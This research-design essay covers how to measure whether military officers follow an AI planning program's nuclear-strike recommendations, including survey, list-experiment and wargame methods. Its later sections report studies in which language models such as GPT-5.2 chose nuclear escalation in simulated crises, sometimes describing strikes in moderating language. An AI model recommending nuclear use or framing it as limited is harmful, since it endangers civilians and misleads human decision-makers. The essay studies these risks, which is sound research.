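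Officers may also be more likely to follow a planning program's recommendation if it cites a doctrine manual. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who had the right answer kept it 92 percent of the time when the AI's wrong advice came without a supporting citation, but only 35 percent of the time when it came with one. Among physicians who were wrong, citations raised acceptance of correct advice from 34 to 77 percent. Researchers could test for this effect in officers by adding a doctrine citation to half of the flawed recommendations.

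Planted flaws measure only whether officers check the work. An officer might catch the harbor error, send the option back for correction and then endorse a nuclear strike that turns out to be a disaster. Another might miss the error but reject the strike on principle. Missing the error would do no harm at the port, because the officer rejected the strike anyway, but a similar miss might do harm with a conventional plan.

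### Settling the analysis beforehand

With five groups, several scenarios and three or four outcomes, the researchers could make dozens of comparisons. If they ran ten independent tests and no effect existed, they would have a 40 percent chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Preregistration limits this problem. The researchers publish a dated plan of their predictions and tests before they collect data, so readers can tell which comparisons were planned and which the team found by searching.

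For the port, the plan should name one main test. The most sensible choice is the effect of AI advice on endorsement of the nuclear option in the first scenario. The plan should also say whether effects will be measured in points or odds, since the effect in the invented example looks different on each scale. The main analysis should include every officer, even those who later misremember who made the recommendation. If the AI's nuclear recommendation is more memorable than the staff's, dropping them would remove more people from one group than the other, and the groups would no longer differ only by chance.

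Preregistration also makes failed predictions harder to hide. Schwartz and Horowitz had registered eleven hypotheses, including that an automated nuclear threat would make people feel more threatened, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of disarmament than an ordinary nuclear threat. In their first public survey, they found no significant difference on any of these three, and they reported this as a surprise. Researchers can still change a registered plan. Jordan and colleagues had registered one method for studying the distance between repeated questions, but they used a simpler one and told readers why.

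The plan should also say what result would count as evidence that the source makes no practical difference. For example, the researchers might treat an effect of less than 5 percentage points in either direction as too small to matter, and require the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie within that range. If about 20 percent of officers endorse the strike whatever the source, the study would need about 490 officers in each group for the interval to extend only 5 points either side of the estimate. Even then, the interval would fit within the range only if the estimate were almost exactly zero.

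## Reaching senior officers and getting candid answers

An experiment with three groups of 490 would need 1,470 officers. *Following Orders or Following the Oath?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2024) had 1,470 respondents, but they were cadets. Senior officers are much scarcer, and researchers need the military's permission to survey those still serving. Officers who worry about their careers may also hesitate to answer frankly about AI and nuclear weapons.

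### Which officers to ask

Cadets are the easiest group to recruit in large numbers, but access to them is still restricted. Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020) described the academy's permission to survey more than 1,400 cadets as unprecedented.

Cadets' views can differ sharply from those of their seniors. In a survey reported by Northwest Military (2021), West Point cadets were three times as likely as seasoned officers to think that people who have never served should refrain from criticising the military. Less than a quarter of all respondents thought so. Cadets are still useful for testing a questionnaire.

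Of the groups researchers can recruit in useful numbers, war college students are the closest match to the colonel at the port. *Polarization versus professionalism* surveyed 137 officers at the Naval War College in 2022. They came from all six services, and most students there have deployed to combat. But the college also teaches mid-level courses, and its students range from navy lieutenants with five years of service to captains with 25, so only some of the 137 would count as senior officers.

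Answers differed across that range. The officers read about two violent protests and said whether they would support sending in troops from the Army's 101st Airborne Division. In one scenario, 13 percent of those with more than 20 years of service supported it, compared with 28 percent of the others. In the other, the figures were 18 and 33 percent. If a nuclear study combined lieutenants and colonels, its average could likewise fail to reflect the views of either group.

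Retired officers are easier to approach and have less to lose by speaking frankly. Researchers have surveyed them about war for decades. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* cites a 1990 study by Brunk, Secrest and Tamashiro of retired American officers' views on morality and war. But many officers retired before planning software could rank courses of action, so researchers should ask when they left and whether they used any.

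Veterans in general are a poor substitute for either group. In *Polarization versus professionalism*, 67 percent of the public supported sending troops to the protests, compared with 23 percent of the serving officers, and veterans in the public sample were no more reluctant than other civilians. Most of those veterans had probably never been senior officers.

Serving generals and admirals would receive the colonel's recommendation, so they need a different vignette, in which the staff has endorsed the option and the commander must decide whether to forward it. The United States has fewer than a thousand such officers, so if a fifth replied, the survey would have fewer than 200 respondents to divide between the experimental groups.

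Officers who have planned nuclear strikes would be the best judges of the option, but there are so few that an experiment limited to them could detect only very large effects. Their time would be better spent checking the scenario before anyone else reads it. Logan's sample of officers and strategists shows that a survey can reach a highly expert group, but the strategists may not have written a nuclear option themselves.

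### Whether civilians would do

Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis found that elites and the public generally respond alike to experimental treatments, which suggests that researchers could learn much of what they want to know from civilians. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that only 19 of the meta-analysis's 162 comparisons (11.7 percent) showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups after correcting for the number of tests. The result held up in many of their checks.

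But small elite samples make differences hard to detect. Suppose a recommendation raises support for an option by 20 points among citizens and 10 among officers, and about 30 percent of people choose the option overall. A study with 1,000 citizens and 100 officers, each split into two equal groups, would find a significant difference between those effects less than one time in five. Correcting for multiple tests would make finding one even less likely. The 143 comparisons without a significant difference may therefore include many real differences.

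Kertzer also argues, in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), that many gaps in political attitudes between elites and the public reflect demographic differences rather than expertise. Officers, for example, are mostly male and highly educated, so a fair comparison would use civilians with similar backgrounds. In the protest study, however, educated men in the public sample were even more willing than other civilians to send troops, so sex and education cannot explain the officers' reluctance. The researchers attribute it to professional commitments built up over a career.

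Nuclear advice could easily be another exception, since officers also have professional norms about who decides on nuclear use. Researchers can pilot the survey on civilians to find confusing wording and estimate how much answers vary, but they need to survey officers to learn how officers respond.

### How many reply

| Sample | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish General Staff course, 2023 and 2025 | 134 | 69% |
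| West Point cadets in the aircraft study, 2025 | 236 | 45% |
| US Naval War College, 2022 | 137 | About 20% |

The cadets earned course points, while the Naval War College officers received no payment and no encouragement from superiors or instructors. The college's administrative staff sent out the survey, and about 70 officers responded in each of two cohorts. At that rate, a team that wanted 300 officers and recruited only at this college would need more than four cohorts, and by then the AI in the questionnaire might be out of date. Recruiting at several colleges at once would be faster but would require more permissions.

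A low response rate biases some findings more than others. Suppose 10 percent of the officers who reply would endorse the nuclear option without advice, compared with 20 percent of those who don't reply. With a response rate of 20 percent, the survey estimate would be 10 percent, while the true figure for the college would be 18 percent. The estimated effect of advice could still be about right if both groups respond to it similarly. *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* examined 50 survey experiments and found broadly similar effects among eager and reluctant participants. But the reluctant participants did eventually answer, so the finding may not apply to officers who never do.

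*Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) gives benchmark response rates by country, type of elite and survey method, which can help a team plan how many people to invite. *Elite Experiments* (Duck of Minerva, 2021) describes recruiting through cold calls, emails and personal networks. It reports that elites were more willing to take part when they were assured of anonymity, knew that an ethics board had approved the study and understood what they would gain from it. The researchers also encountered racial privilege and gender discrimination, so who sends the invitation may affect who accepts.

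Insiders can get access more easily. Lushenko taught at one of the two colleges he surveyed, and researchers with ties to West Point ran the survey there. But officers may be less frank with a colleague or instructor than with a stranger, so an insider could arrange access and have an outside team collect the answers.

### Permission to survey serving officers

The main Pentagon rule is *DoD Surveys* (2015), a Department of Defense instruction last amended in 2017. The department's Office of People Analytics still lists the 2017 version, now under the name "DoW Surveys". The instruction covers surveys of people from more than one of the department's components, such as the Army and the Navy, and surveys of department personnel that outsiders request. It doesn't apply when a component surveys only its own people, so an Army War College survey of Army officers would be exempt. A joint survey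 with the Naval War College would be covered.

For a survey that the instruction covers, approval goes roughly as follows:

1. A component of the department requests the survey and shows that earlier surveys cannot supply the information.
2. OPA carries out an initial review within 15 working days. It checks that the survey is the least burdensome way to get good data, that people consent and that their identities are protected. Complex surveys may need further reviews.
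3. If OPA recommends disapproval and the parties cannot settle the matter, the under secretary for personnel decides.
4. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles the department's paperwork, issues a licence number that must appear on the survey.

The instruction defines a "survey requestor" as a component of the department, so in practice a university team would need a sponsor inside the department. The instruction has no separate clause for generals and admirals.

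Researchers can seek federal clearance to survey generals, as one doctoral project at Liberty University did. OMB.report's *The Underrepresentation of Women in Executive Leadership Survey* records the project's request to collect 90 responses from Air Force general officers and senior civilian executives. The same route might be harder for the port experiment because nuclear use is a more sensitive subject than careers.

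Ethics review is a separate requirement, and neither approval can replace the other. According to guidance from Michigan State University, the Pentagon's rules on human research cover studies the Pentagon supports, and giving outsiders access to its personnel for recruitment counts as support. A university could therefore be subject to these rules without receiving Pentagon money.

The services and colleges add their own conditions. *Survey Control*, from Air University, the Air Force's professional education centre, requires a sponsor with authority over every subject in the questions. The port questionnaire covers AI, nuclear targeting and civilian harm, which may belong to different offices, and any of them could object. Air University's reviewers also ask whether the results would be "actionable and mission-related". A team could satisfy them by presenting the study as a test of training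 for staffs that use planning software, but the sponsor might then want to change the questions or see the results first.

### What classification rules out

Leaving real plans out of the port scenario keeps the questions unclassified, but the answers could still reveal secrets. For example, an officer who knows the real plans might write in a comment box that nobody would use that yield against a port. An Air University survey form requires a security manager to review the questions before the survey goes out, but that review cannot prevent a careless comment. The safest questionnaire would therefore offer fixed answers and no comment box.

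Removing the comment box would mean losing comments that can explain the numerical results. In Lushenko's conjoint experiment, for example, one officer's rule for weighing civilian deaths against soldiers' lives helped explain the results. Researchers could replace the box with a list of reasons drawn from interviews, but officers could then report only the reasons on the list.

A classified study could use realistic plans, but the rules for one are demanding. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research* lists several. A full meeting of the ethics board must review the study, with at least one voting member from outside the federal government. Researchers must tell participants that the research is classified and what that means for them. The board must also decide whether participants need to see classified material to give informed consent.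 Outsiders probably couldn't check the data or repeat the experiment. It would be better to run the main study unclassified and reserve a small classified version for nuclear planners.

### When policy supplies the correct answer

Officials have promised to keep a human "in the loop", so an officer might think the approved response to a machine's nuclear recommendation is to reject it. Researchers could then be unable to tell social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, from algorithm aversion.

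Suppose 20 of 100 officers would endorse the nuclear option on the staff's advice, and 20 of another 100 would endorse it on the AI's. If five of those 20 in the AI group hide this by choosing a conventional option, the study will report a source effect of −5 percentage points. Officers would appear to resist the AI's advice when some of them were only protecting their reputations. If officers felt the same pressure in both groups, most of the bias would cancel out.

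One remedy is to state in every version that the command has approved both the staff and the program to rank options, and that a human commander makes the decision. Either choice would then comply with policy. But official approval may make the program more persuasive, in which case the results would apply only to approved programs.

Another way to get candid answers is to ask officers what most of their colleagues would do, which lets them express an unpopular view without admitting they hold it. But people may be wrong about what others think. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of the American public and found that elites overestimated how isolationist the public was. Officers may know their colleagues better than elites know the public, but their answers would still be guesses.

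### A list experiment in numbers

A list experiment lets officers admit to something without saying so directly. A random half see four harmless statements, such as "I prefer written briefs to slides". The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, "I would support a nuclear option mainly because an AI system ranked it first." Both groups report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.15, the difference implies that 15 percent agree with the sensitive statement. This assumes that officers count honestly and that the fifth statement does not change their answers to the others.

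An officer who reports "3" could have agreed with any three of the five statements, but an officer who agrees with all five cannot answer truthfully without revealing agreement with the sensitive statement. If half the officers agree with each harmless statement, independently of the others, one officer in 16 will agree with all four and will lose this protection if they also agree with the sensitive one.

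Hiding the answers makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If 300 officers answered the sensitive question directly and 15 percent said yes, the standard error would be √(0.15 × 0.85/300), or about 0.021. In the list experiment, the count of harmless statements has a variance of 1, and the sensitive one adds 0.1275. With 150 officers per group, the standard error is √(1/150 + 1.1275/150), or about 0.119.

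| Method | Margin of error with 300 officers | Officers needed for a 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±4 points | 300 |
| List, harmless statements that split opinion | ±23 points | About 10,000 |
| List, harmless statements with predictable answers | ±14 points | About 3,400 |

The last row uses statements chosen to make the count vary less. Nearly everyone agrees with one, hardly anyone agrees with another, and the remaining two contradict each other, so most officers agree with just one of them. The variance falls from 1 to about 0.3, but officers' answers are also less private. Most officers would now report "2" if they rejected the sensitive statement, so a "3" suggests that an officer agreed with it. Under these assumptions, about half of the officers who saw the sensitive statement and answered "3" would have agreed with it, compared with about a fifth with the other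 list. To get more precise estimates, a team therefore has to either survey more officers or give them less privacy.

The method can still reveal answers that a direct question would miss. When Brooks and colleagues gave cadets a way to obscure their preferences, many supported following civilian orders even when the orders conflicted with democratic traditions. With the first list above, a sample of 1,470 would have a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a view held by a large minority.

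With only 300 officers, a list experiment would be too imprecise to replace the choice between strike options. The AI group and the staff group would each have to be split between the two versions of the list, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 47 percentage points. A better plan is to run the list experiment on a large sample of cadets and ask a separate random group of cadets the sensitive question directly. A large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to doubt officers' direct answers, but a small gap would be less informative because colonels may have more to hide than cadets.

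### Superiors, small groups and sceptical experts

Officers might also worry that a superior will see their answers. In the vignette they imagine their name on an endorsement, so the instructions must make clear that nobody will record their real name. Officers in the Naval War College survey were assured that nobody could attribute answers to individuals and that there were no "correct" answers. An outside university could go further by hosting the questionnaire and accepting anonymous responses. But it could not then confirm who had answered, send reminders only to those who had not, or contact the same officers a year later.

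Removing names may not keep officers anonymous in a small sample. Suppose 300 officers report their rank in three bands, which of six services they belong to, their sex and whether they have nuclear experience. There are 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 72 possible combinations, with an average of about four officers in each. Many combinations would contain just one person, whom a colleague could recognise. At the Naval War College's request, the researchers there did not ask about age, race or education.

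Without those questions, researchers cannot tell whether a gap between officers and civilians comes from the profession or from background, a distinction Kertzer considers very important. They might also miss disagreements among officers. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021), based on more than 1,200 officers and West Point cadets, found that those in the minority by race, gender or politics sometimes held considerably different views from their peers. A compromise is to ask about only the two or three characteristics named in the analysis plan, use broad categories and withhold results for small groups. Other researchers would then have less data for checking the findings.

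Experts can also reject the scenario. Several officers wrote to the Naval War College researchers that the law forbade the troop deployments in the survey. They were mistaken, and the researchers had designed the scenarios around the legal exceptions. But an officer who thinks an option is illegal is no longer answering the intended question. In the port scenario, officers might object that no regional staff would receive a nuclear option in this form or that a landing force would have dispersed by evening.

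Retired planners could find such objections before the survey begins, and a sentence in the vignette could answer the common ones. Smetana and colleagues told their participants that the government was divided between a nuclear and a conventional response, which conveyed that leaders considered both feasible. But extra detail has drawbacks. *Abstraction in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) examines the trade-offs between abstract and detailed scenarios. For the port, each added fact about the weapon or the staff would make the situation more specific and bring the text closer to classified practice.

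The questionnaire should still ask at the end how realistic the scenario was, but researchers should not drop the officers who found it implausible. Some may have found it so because a machine recommended a nuclear strike, and that reaction is part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

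## Whether survey answers predict conduct in a crisis

Using survey answers to predict conduct in a crisis raises a question of external validity, which is whether a result found in one setting holds in another. An officer who answers the port questionnaire at a war college has probably slept the night before. Nobody is dying as the officer reads, colleagues don't interrupt, and there will be no inquiry afterward. Even a candid answer describes only what the officer expects to do, which may differ from what he or she would do after two weeks of war.

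Surveys could overstate or understate how readily officers would follow the program in a crisis, and it is hard to guess which. Fatigue would probably make officers more willing to accept a ranking without checking it, as the time limit may have done in Burga's simulation. Fear could make them want to strike first, or it could make them take the risk of retaliation more seriously. An officer who has to defend a recommendation in front of a general might check the program's work more carefully, or might use it to avoid responsibility.

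A gap between survey answers and conduct in a crisis, like a low response rate, could distort the estimated share of officers who endorse the nuclear option while leaving the estimated effect of advice roughly right. The estimated effect would also be wrong if the crisis changed how officers respond to advice, as exhaustion easily could.

### What wargames restore

In a wargame, people play decision-makers in an invented conflict, usually in groups and for hours at a time. Senior US officials played many during the Cold War, including some about possible nuclear war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of these games to find out why players held back from nuclear attacks. Fear of nuclear retaliation was part of the reason, but players also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

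The port scenario weakens the last of these reasons, because conventional strikes have already failed to disperse the landing force. An anonymous questionnaire weakens the concern for reputation, because nobody will learn what an officer chose. Researchers promise anonymity to get candid answers, but it may also remove a restraint that officers feel in practice.

Pauly's players were far closer to real nuclear advisers than most survey respondents are. But nobody randomly assigned them to different versions of a crisis, so the records cannot isolate what caused their restraint, and players may have given their colleagues the reasons that sounded most respectable. Reviewing the article in *Article Review 120*, Ludvik (2019) observes that the historical answer to Pauly's question is an almost unqualified no. The games match that record, but any method that always predicted restraint would match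 it too.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) combined a wargame with random assignment in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Their 580 players included students, diplomats, naval officers and nuclear experts, and 56 percent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Teams of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state for about three hours. A neighbour of equal strength seized a border region, then invaded and readied its nuclear forces. Some teams learned that they could disable the enemy's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, some that the enemy could disable theirs, some both and some neither.

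No team launched a nuclear attack in the first crisis. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had the cyberweapon. Among teams with the cyberweapon, 21 percent of those without the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those with it. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They had described the cyberweapon and the vulnerability with nearly identical warnings about uncertainty, but players tended to trust the cyberweapon and play down the vulnerability. A planning program's confident forecast might embolden a staff in the same way, though the game did not include such a forecast.

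A game like this needs many participants for each data point, and 580 people produced at most 115 team decisions per crisis. If each of the four groups had about 28 teams, roughly six teams in the group with only the weapon used nuclear weapons. Chance alone would produce a gap of six teams to none about 2 percent of the time. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent would take about 590 officers in teams of five, compared with 118 in the survey design for the port.

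The extra cost lets researchers observe group discussion, which can change the result a great deal. One of Schneider and colleagues' players reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A questionnaire would have counted that player as a vote for nuclear use. In the invented example for the port, a machine's recommendation raised individual endorsement of the nuclear option from 10 to 16 percent. If these officers served in staffs of five, voted independently and followed the majority, the share of staffs endorsing it would rise from about 1 percent to 3 percent. In a real discussion, though, one persuasive officer could sway the other four for or against nuclear use.

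Schneider and colleagues also compared an online version of the game with an identical survey. In the game, 97.5 percent of participants correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73 percent in the survey. Careless reading would usually make a survey understate the effect of advice. If 27 percent of officers never noticed who had recommended the nuclear option, a true effect of 12 points would appear as about 9. War college students may read more carefully than those respondents did. Comparing the nuclear choices in the two formats would have been more useful, because the choices could differ for reasons other than comprehension.

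In the game, no opponent reacted to what a team did, and the teams chose from a preset list of actions. They played a cabinet with the power to launch and received no recommendations, so the game could not measure the effect of advice.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a randomised trial of crisis simulations, run in early 2023, in which CSIS varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The players had ten or more years of national security experience. This information had no observable effect on their strategy. However, the trial did not test how players respond to advice from their own side's AI.

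Virtual reality can add the time pressure and some of the sense of being there that surveys lack. In the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality simulation, participants have limited time to choose among nuclear options. Their role is closer to a president's during a missile alert than to the colonel's.

All of these formats give an imperfect picture of how people behave in war. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation more often led to nuclear use. Heavily automated games may also differ from others in their players and scenarios, so the automation may not be the cause. Still, if a survey and a wargame gave different results, that alone would not prove the survey wrong.

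### What a machine might recommend

How much harm officers could do by following a program depends on what it recommends. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an early study of this question by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared human experts with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the differences depended on the model and on whether it had to write out a discussion between players or only state their actions.

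Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models are long out of date and that the game offered no nuclear options. It still matters for method that the models could not reproduce the influence of a player's background and personal preferences, and that the discussions they wrote lacked real interaction. Researchers who could not recruit enough colonels therefore had no good reason to simulate them with those models.

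In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and nuclear-level actions sometimes escalated further by accident.

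Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how many of those sides reached each level at least once.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Tactical use" or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

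### What happened in 95 percent of the games

The Heritage Foundation's proposal for nuclear AI gives 95 percent as the share of simulated conflicts in which models used nuclear weapons. Payne similarly wrote that "nuclear use was near-universal" in a blog post quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But the announcement from King's College London, where Payne works, described tactical use as less common than threats, while also reporting tactical use in 95 percent of games.

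Payne's paper gives 95 percent for two different things, and the table is consistent with both. Both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, since only one of the 42 sides never signalled. At least one side passed the mark for tactical use in 95 percent of games as well, so anyone who cites 95 percent for nuclear use is quoting Payne correctly. Tactical use was less common when counted by side, since only 32 of the 42 passed that mark.

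It is less clear that weapons went off in all 20 games. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upward as tactical use, but two of the higher actions are only threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made a strategic threat without the full consequences of nuclear war. Under the game's rules, this means that no state had yet used a weapon. If these occasions were in three separate games and no state used a weapon later in any of them, states used weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent.

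The count also includes accidents. Both times GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action and the game had escalated it. A threat against the opponent's forces is one step below a limited nuclear strike, so an accident could turn the threat into a strike. The safest reading is that nuclear weapons were used in most games, but in no more than 95 percent of them.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action on a turn gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding meant losing territory, which makes it less surprising that no model ever chose one of the eight concessions. In one scenario, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A program that recommends escalation under these conditions might give quite different advice to a staff whose commander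 wants the harbor usable again within a month.

The effect of deadlines is more worrying. GPT-5.2 played six sides in games without a scenario deadline and crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use on one of them. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold on all eight of its sides. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes near the end of one game, its output described them as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". A colonel facing a deadline could receive a recommendation in similar wording, which would make the option sound moderate.

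### The case against reading AI games as wargames

Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in wargaming, object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* to the way commentators used Payne's results, though they consider Payne's paper itself thoughtful. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, including the reasons players give in the discussion afterwards, and that a game between language models yields data only about language models. They consider it a category error to treat such a game as a forecast of how people would fight a nuclear war.

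Panda and Reddie also think the escalation was predictable. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and much less deals with accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn from the threats without seeing the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie concede that nobody can be sure how much such material influences a model. It also fits poorly with GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines, since the model's training was the same in the games with deadlines.

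Their main criticism is right about human crises, but it matters less for predicting what advice a staff might receive. If a command uses a language model to draft options, the model's tendencies become part of the planning, wherever they came from. Payne's tournament is still indirect evidence of those tendencies, because the models played national leaders trying to win, not advisers to a commander.

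### Newer tests give very different answers

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tournament with newer models. Two studies from August 2026 tested models directly on related questions, and their results differ from each other even more than from Payne's.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 76 escalation scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. When the researchers added sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a tactical nuclear strike as a possible response, only DeepSeek chose nuclear threats or use significantly more often, by 5.4 percentage points.

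Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a strategy game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, but said that the country's leaders expected to win. Four models launched almost every time. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs with English instructions and 17 percent with Japanese instructions.

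All three studies included GPT-5.2, so the contrast between them can't come simply from testing different models.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state, no scenario deadline | 17% of sides played |
| Payne | Lead a state, with a deadline | 100% of sides played |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |

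Part of the difference arises because a side in Payne's games had many chances to use a weapon. A model that did so in 2 percent of its decisions would do so at least once in about 20 percent of games lasting 11 turns, the average with a deadline. The large gap that remains presumably comes from the instructions, the stakes and the list of actions. To learn what its planning program will recommend, a command therefore has to test the installed program with its own instructions and documents rather than rely on how the underlying model scored elsewhere.

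The same program may answer a question differently each time it is asked. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on 24 percent of the escalation questions a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Suppose a program ranks the nuclear option first 20 percent of the time. An officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that ranking at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and could print only the answer that supports their argument. Unlike the War College examiners, the officer would not have to persuade the program to change its answer.

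### Models' choices and officers' acceptance

These studies count what models choose when no officer stands between the choice and the outcome. A survey experiment measures how officers respond once a recommendation has arrived. To estimate how many nuclear endorsements a program would cause, a command needs both:

Extra endorsements = share of cases in which the program recommends the nuclear option × AI advice effect

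The danger from officers' willingness to follow advice depends on how often the program recommends nuclear use. With the 6-point advice effect from the invented example, a program that recommended it in 2 percent of cases would add about one endorsement in every 800 decisions, while one that recommended it in 95 percent of cases would add about one in every 18.

The multiplication assumes that the advice effect stays the same however often the program recommends nuclear weapons, but it might not. Officers could learn to ignore a program that ranks the nuclear option first every week, as Burga's participants may have learned to ignore false alarms. They might find it much harder to dismiss a program that had never ranked that option first before.

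### Checking the survey with a wargame

The European Leadership Network, a think tank, wants governments to fund experimental wargames that show how people and machines work together under pressure. Such a game could reuse the questionnaire's port scenario and recommendations. Teams of five officers would act as the planning staff and receive reports for several hours before the evening deadline.

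The most direct check is to compare each officer's survey answers with how that officer votes in a war game. Officers would complete the questionnaire a month before the game, under a code that links their answers to their votes without revealing names. During the game, each would vote privately before the team talks. If officers who rejected the machine's nuclear option in the questionnaire endorse it at the end of a long and confusing day, the survey has understated the danger. Answering the questionnaire might commit officers to a position, so a random half should play the game without having seen it.

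The private votes also provide a larger sample. With 300 officers, the game would have only 60 teams. If half of the teams received the machine's recommendation and half received none, the game could reliably detect a rise in team endorsements from 10 percent to about 40 percent, but not a much smaller one. The private votes before the discussion would provide 300 individual responses to compare. A second private vote afterwards would show whether the discussion had weakened the effect of the advice or spread it to more officers.

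A game could also test how much the planted harbor error matters. In the invented survey result, 60 percent of officers reported the error when the staff made the recommendation and 45 percent when the AI did. If all five members of a team read the table independently, and anyone who notices the error speaks up, 99 percent of teams would catch it after the staff's advice and 95 percent after the AI's, narrowing the gap from 15 points to about 4. But staffs divide up their work. If only one officer reads the table, the gap stays at 15 points, and if the others assume the program has already checked it, perhaps nobody reads it. The game's software could record who opened the table and when.

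Researchers could also use a game to test whether officers endorse bad options because they expect a superior to reject them. They could have retired generals play the commander and tell a random half of the teams that this commander questions every recommendation closely. If the other teams endorsed the machine's nuclear option more often, they would have been relying on the commander to catch the mistake. The generals' decisions would show whether they caught it.
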